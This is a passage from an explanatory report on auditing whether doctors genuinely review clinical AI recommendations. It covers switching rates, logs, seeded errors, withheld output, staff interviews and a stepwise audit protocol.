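The program alone is right in 1 − *w* of cases. Doctors improve on it only if *w* × *c* is greater than (1 − *w*) × *f*, or equivalently, if *c* / *f* is greater than (1 − *w*) / *w*. When 10% of recommendations are wrong, doctors have to be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong one as a right one. Clinic A's doctors are 27 times as likely. A more accurate program requires much more selective doctors. If the program were wrong only 2% of the time, they would have to be more than 49 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one.

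The algebra works only for yes-or-no decisions. A doctor choosing among five treatments can reject one wrong treatment and pick another wrong one, so auditors also have to check her final choice.

Auditors should also be wary of any single score that combines people's responses to right and wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But people rejected wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%).

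### Recording the judgement before the advice

A doctor who accepts a wrong recommendation may have given up a correct opinion of her own, or she may have made the same mistake independently. The program replaced her judgement only in the first case. To tell the cases apart, an auditor needs to know what the doctor thought before she saw the output.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance to make this comparison. An auditor can express the two as rates of switching:

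- Beneficial switching, which is the same as relative AI reliance, is how often a person who was wrong at first adopts right advice.
- Harmful switching, which is 1 minus relative self-reliance, is how often a person who was right at first adopts wrong advice.

Suppose clinic A's doctors had recorded their first judgements in all 1,000 cases.

| First judgement | Recommendation | Cases | Kept first judgement | Switched |
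|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 75 | 60 | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | 120 | 20 | 100 |
| Right | Right | 780 | 780 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 25 | 25 | 0 |

The harmful switching rate is 15 out of 75, or 20%, and the beneficial switching rate is 100 out of 120, or 83%. The doctors accepted 40 wrong recommendations, but in only 15 of those cases did they abandon a correct opinion. A remedy for automation bias could therefore prevent at most 15 of the errors. In the other 25 cases, the doctors had already made the same mistake as the program, and they need better training or a better test. The override log would show only 80 disagreements, although the doctors initially disagreed with the program 195 times and switched in 115 of those cases.

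Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the first decision and the advice agree. If a doctor plans to order a scan, the program recommends one and she orders it, nobody can tell whether she relied on the program or on her own judgement. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the same point. An auditor should still count these cases, because a doctor and a program that often make the same mistakes are a poor check on each other.

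The measures need more testing on professionals. Schemmer and colleagues tried them on about 200 online workers who had to spot fake hotel reviews. Explanations raised beneficial switching from 30% to 39%, while harmful switching rose from 28% to 31%, an increase that could easily be chance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* examined 22 experiments, 20 of them with novices, and found little agreement on which measures to use. However, the trial of GPT-5 with kidney specialists shows that doctors can record their answers before and after advice without much difficulty.

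The method fails if there is no first judgement to record. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) notes that students often consult ChatGPT before they have any answer of their own. A doctor who asks a language model for possible diagnoses before she has thought of any is in the same position, and asking her to write down her own ideas first changes how she works.

A language model may also copy the doctor. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a later analysis of 58 cases from the *From Tool to Teammate* trial. The model gave all of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered after her, compared with 3% when it answered first. If a doctor types her opinion into the record and the model reads it, the model's agreement is very weak evidence that she is right. An auditor should therefore run the model on the same patient information without her opinion.

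### The tests and how far anyone has tried them

First judgements are only one source of evidence, and each of the tests below can catch something that they miss.

| Test | What it can detect | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Log analysis | Sign-offs too fast for any review | Journalists and researchers have used it in healthcare |
| Seeded errors in simulated or old cases | Failure to notice wrong output | Researchers have tried it in medicine |
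| Seeded errors in live work | Failure to notice threats on an ordinary day | Airports; unsafe to copy with real patients |
| Randomly withheld or delayed output | How much the output changes decisions | Clinical trials; a proposal as a routine audit |
| Periods without the system | Lost skill | Researchers have tried it in colonoscopy |
| Confidential interviews | Pressure not to override | Common in research; rare in guidance on monitoring |

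### What logs can and cannot prove

Logs are the easiest evidence to collect because the software can record them continuously. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, includes logs of both the AI's outputs and the clinicians' responses. A hospital may have to ask its vendor for logs of the responses, since even the EU's AI Act does not clearly require them. An auditor would want to know when the output appeared, whether the doctor opened the chart or image, when she signed, what she decided, and how many other cases she signed in the same minute.

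An auditor can sometimes use logs to prove that nobody reviewed a case, as with batches of refusals like those reported at Cigna, but can hardly ever use them to prove that somebody did. Short review times can also mislead, because a doctor who examined the patient an hour ago may need only five seconds to see that a recommendation is sensible. Unless a review time is impossibly short, it is only a reason to look more closely, ideally after timing a careful colleague on similar cases.

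An average review time can hide cursory reviews. Suppose a reviewer spends two minutes on each of her first 30 files and four seconds on each of the last ten. Her average is about a minute and a half, which looks fine, but ten patients got no real review. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists this kind of aggregation as one way monitoring fails, along with incomplete logs and logs that lack clinical detail.

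For messages that an AI drafts and a doctor sends, the log can also record how much she changed. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that researchers commonly measure this by edit distance, roughly the number of changes needed to turn the draft into the final message. In real pilots, clinicians had to edit nearly every draft they used. But an edit doesn't show that the doctor caught the errors, since she can soften the tone of a message and leave a wrong dose in it. When Biro and colleagues gave doctors drafts with errors in them, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Logs would have revealed this only to somebody who knew where the errors were.

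### Planting errors on purpose

Seeded errors solve that problem because the auditor puts them there. Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a checklist*, tried this with eight physicists at a Texas cancer centre who check radiotherapy plans before treatment. Each physicist reviewed ten plans generated by an automated tool, five of which contained a serious deliberate error, such as treatment aimed at the wrong side of the body. Together they caught 27 of the 40 errors. Two weeks later, with new plans and a 90-item checklist, they caught 35 of 40, although practice may explain part of the improvement.

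Catch rates varied widely by type of error. Without the checklist, the physicists caught only a quarter of the errors in which the plan's overall dose was too high or too low. In a second test on trainees, none of those working without a checklist noticed that the dose failed to cover the target properly. An audit should therefore report the catch rate for each type of error. Otherwise, a ward that routinely misses one dangerous type could still pass on its average.

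A catch rate of 68% may also be better than it sounds. Nealon and colleagues cite earlier research in which this kind of review caught 63% of errors alone, while all the hospital's checks combined caught 97%. A hospital can tolerate an imperfect reviewer if other people check the same plan later. But it should not assume they will catch what the first reviewer missed if they all see the same convincing output.

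The planted errors should be ones the system might make. Nealon and colleagues chose theirs from a failure modes and effects analysis, the method Liu and colleagues recommend for auditing a system. Liu and colleagues also note that AI tends to make different mistakes from people. Between 60% and 70% of human errors in medical imaging are failures of perception, such as not searching the whole image. An auditor who plants errors like these may learn little about how doctors cope with the system. The best source of planted errors is probably the system's own past mistakes.

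*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes a procedure for checking AI in science that would suit this kind of audit. The checker establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy and introduces a single known change, so it is clear what a reviewer missed. The paper cautions that anyone using the procedure in patient care must first validate it with clinical cases.

These tests should use simulated or past cases, because a false recommendation about a current patient could harm her before anyone withdrew it. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* describes a separate test platform for tools that handle patient messages, because early testing inside the live record system could endanger patients and their data. Hospitals without suitable past cases could write new ones with the help of a language model. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial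 Intelligence Risk Estimates* says such help has made large simulations affordable. But its cases were text, and reading a description of a mammogram doesn't test whether a radiologist can find an abnormality in the image.

Seeding more errors gives a more precise estimate of how often doctors catch them. If doctors catch 15 out of 50, the measured rate is 30%, but the true rate could be roughly 17% to 43%. If they catch 60 out of 200, the range narrows to about 24% to 36%. These ranges assume that every case is independent. If five doctors each review the same ten errors, the 50 results contain less information than 50 separate ones would, so the range is wider. A test with five errors per person, like the one in Texas, can provide useful information about a department but very little about one physicist.

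### What airports have learned from testing live

People tend to try harder when they know they are being tested, so airports test security staff during ordinary work. The x-ray machine occasionally adds a stored image of a gun or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

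Real bombs are so rare that screeners get worse at spotting them. Adding fake ones keeps screeners alert and gives them feedback. A doctor whose program is right 98% of the time has a similar problem, because the program's errors are also rare.

But the fakes have to be convincing. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the fake images, and the screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. For images that the machine had added to loose items in a tray, the figure was 65%. Screeners might learn to look for these flaws instead of looking for bombs. Doctors could likewise learn to recognize seeded cases if every one came from a patient with an odd name or no previous visits.

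Hospitals can adopt some of this without endangering anyone by placing old cases in a radiologist's ordinary list and withdrawing them as soon as she signs the reports. No current patient's care would depend on those reports, though current patients would wait slightly longer for their own. The hospital would also need a reliable way to keep the test reports out of real records.

### Withholding the output

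A hospital can measure how much a program affects everyday decisions by hiding its output in a random sample of cases. Planted errors do not show this. Suppose the program recommends "no scan" for 1,000 patients, and the software hides this from doctors for 200 of them. If doctors scan 5% of the patients whose recommendation they saw and 20% of the others, the program has prevented about 15 scans per 100 patients. Auditors can then follow up both groups to see whether the missing scans mattered.

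A difference of this kind shows that the program influenced the doctors, but not that it replaced their judgement, since they may have weighed the advice and found it persuasive. If there is no difference, the doctors may be judging independently, ignoring the program, or changing their minds equally often in both directions. The test is therefore most informative when the audit also records doctors' judgements before they see the advice, or plants deliberate errors in it.

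Withholding the AI's output is ethical only when nobody has good evidence that patients need it. It would be wrong for a hospital to hide allergy warnings, for example. Delaying the output is much easier to justify, because the doctor still gets the advice a few seconds after recording her own view. Amoei and colleagues would have clinicians record their own view first in every case. But in an emergency even a short delay may be too long, and on a busy ward clinicians will start typing anything to make the answer appear, so an auditor should look for first judgements that took only two seconds.

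The case for using delay to measure judgement is stronger than the case for using it to improve judgement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept an answer, among the methods that improved reliance in experiments. But Amoei and colleagues cite a trial with medical students in which cognitive forcing did not reduce diagnostic errors.

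Switching the AI off for whole days tests whether clinicians could cope if it failed. The hospital should choose the days at random, so that the effect of removing the AI is less likely to be confused with other changes. In the Polish colonoscopy study, for example, the patients changed at about the same time as the technology. Even random days can exaggerate the loss of skill, because staff have built their routines around the AI and will be slower without it for a while. Having clinicians read old cases without the AI avoids that disruption and carries no risk to patients.

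### Asking clinicians about pressure

None of these tests explains why a doctor deferred to the program. She may have trusted it, or she may have wanted to avoid the form and the call from her manager that followed every override. A confidential interview can reveal the reason. Good questions are specific, such as how many clicks an override takes, what happened the last time somebody disagreed with the program, who sees the figures, and what she does when ten cases are waiting.

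Official guidance has mostly neglected this source. *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation* (Evans, Bryant and colleagues) reviewed 32 frameworks for developing and evaluating these tools. Only five considered how the tools affect clinicians' behaviour, and none suggested involving clinicians in monitoring after a tool goes into use.

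Interviews are poor evidence of whether people catch errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* explains that people can report great trust in a system without being able to tell its good advice from its bad. Staff may also say what is safe to say, especially if the interviewer works for their employer. So auditors should use interviews to explain the other results. For example, if doctors say they are free to override the system but catch only 30% of planted errors, more freedom probably won't help.

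### A protocol, in order

The hospital should begin by writing down what the clinician is supposed to add. For the scan program, it might claim that the doctor decides on every scan herself and treats the program as a second opinion. A claim that she "remains in the loop" is too vague to test. If nobody can describe a case where she should disagree with the program, the hospital should admit that the program decides, and audit patient outcomes instead.

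Next, the hospital chooses evidence that could disprove the claim that the model supports clinicians' judgement rather than replacing it. It first needs to test the model on its own patients, because it must know which recommendations were wrong to calculate how often clinicians reject wrong and right ones. It could then log every decision, record clinicians' judgements before they see the model's recommendation in a random tenth of cases, and run a yearly test with deliberately inserted errors.

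The hospital sets its thresholds before anyone sees the results. It might require doctors to catch at least half of the seeded errors, to keep harmful switching below 20%, and to be selective enough to improve on the program. These numbers are illustrative, and a hospital should set stricter ones where a mistake could kill. It also has to decide how to treat uncertainty. If doctors catch 15 of 50 errors, the whole plausible range for their catch rate lies below half, so they have failed. If they catch 22, the range runs from about 30% to 58%, so the result is inconclusive, and the hospital should test more cases or restrict the program in the meantime.

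Amoei and colleagues propose checking, before a language model goes into use, whether it and the clinicians make mistakes on the same patients. In their invented example, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of 1,000 cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but the hospital finds 1.5%, about twice as many. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected from independent errors. By their own calculation, though, a clinician and model with independent errors would pass this test in only 3% of 1,000-case audits and 60% of 20,000-case audits. Few hospitals could audit 20,000 cases. Comparing errors case by case is a good idea, but this threshold would need loosening before a hospital could use it. Amoei and colleagues know of nobody who has yet published such a comparison from a hospital's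 own cases.

The people who judge the results should have nothing to gain from a pass. This rules out the developer and the manager who bought the program. Ward staff can help write realistic cases as long as someone else keeps the answers.

Assessors will often be unsure of the right answer. If a patient had no scan and moved away, nobody may ever know whether she needed one. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of clinical AI, lets assessors answer "uncertain" when asked whether a decision contained an error, and requires them to write any correction they offer before they see the one a model has drafted. In a pilot, ten assessors rated the same 50 errors to measure how far they agreed. An auditor could also calculate the results twice, counting the doubtful recommendations as right the first time and wrong the second. If the verdict changes, the audit is inconclusive.

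Assessors should judge doubtful cases by what the doctor knew at the time. The usual definition of appropriate reliance, which *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) quotes, depends only on whether the AI turned out to be right. Suppose a program advises against scanning a patient who has a 10% chance of a bleed, and the doctor sensibly orders the scan anyway. Nine times out of ten there will be no bleed, and under that definition the doctor will have relied on the program inappropriately.

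A failed audit must lead to something. *Keeping an Eye on AI* would give the people in charge of oversight the authority to restrict or suspend the AI, and Amoei and colleagues want named people who can pause it. What they do next should depend on the results:

- If doctors switch to wrong advice and their review times are very short, the hospital should reduce the number of cases per doctor.
- If they take their time and still switch, it should change what the screen shows, or hide the output until they have made up their minds.
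- If they reject good advice, they may need to see evidence that the program works.
- If they and the program make the same mistakes, more review by the same people will not help, and the hospital needs a different test or a different program.

If none of this works, the hospital can withdraw the program or, where the law allows and the program is accurate enough, openly hand the task over to it.

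Finally, the hospital repeats the audit after every significant update, even one that makes the program more accurate. Suppose an update halves the errors at clinic A from 100 to 50, but all 50 that disappear are ones the doctors used to catch. They now catch 10 of the remaining 50 and still reject 20 right recommendations. The program alone is now right 95.0% of the time, but with the doctors it is still right only 94.0% of the time. The doctors used to improve the program's decisions and now make them slightly worse. Amoei and colleagues call this complementarity drift. If a vendor issues an update every month, a full audit after each one would be hard to sustain. A hospital could instead run each new version on a stored set of old cases, and bring the doctors back only if many of the answers have changed.

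### Gaming, surveillance and cost

People will be tempted to manipulate any measure that affects their jobs or their hospital's licence. A required override rate is the easiest to manipulate, since clinic B could meet it by reversing recommendations at random. Staff can meet a minimum review time by leaving a file open while they do something else. Tests with seeded errors are harder to manipulate, but staff can warn each other about the errors, and a vendor who learns what they are can adjust the program to avoid them. Auditors should therefore replace the test cases regularly. They should also never reward a high rejection rate for wrong advice without checking the rate for right advice, or doctors will reject more of everything.

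Staff may also behave differently while someone is watching. An auditor can estimate this effect by comparing review times during the test with those logged in ordinary weeks. If doctors spend three minutes on each test case and 20 seconds on each real one, their catch rate in the test reflects the best they can do rather than what patients usually get. Auditors can fairly tell staff that tests take place without telling them which cases are tests.

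Hospitals can use the same logs that protect patients to watch employees second by second. Nurses who expect a manager to discipline them over their review times will learn to produce times that look good, and they won't be honest in interviews. The hospital could give individual results only to the clinician concerned, report the rest by department, and keep all of it out of personnel files unless somebody is plainly dangerous. Airports, by contrast, act on each screener's score. Nealon and colleagues also planned an individual test, in which physicists would have to catch every seeded error before they could use the planning tool, with more training for those who missed any. This is a reasonable requirement for starting to use the tool, if the test has enough errors to be fair.

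A test that matches the program's real error rate takes many hours of doctors' time. If the program is wrong in 2% of cases, doctors have to review 2,500 cases to see 50 errors, which takes 83 hours at two minutes per case. A test in which 10% of cases are wrong needs only 500 cases and 17 hours, but it makes doctors more suspicious than they would be at work, so it will probably overstate how many errors they catch in practice. A hospital could run the shorter test every year and treat the result as an upper limit. Small hospitals could share a bank of cases, so that they pay only once for the expensive part, which is getting experts to agree on the right answers.
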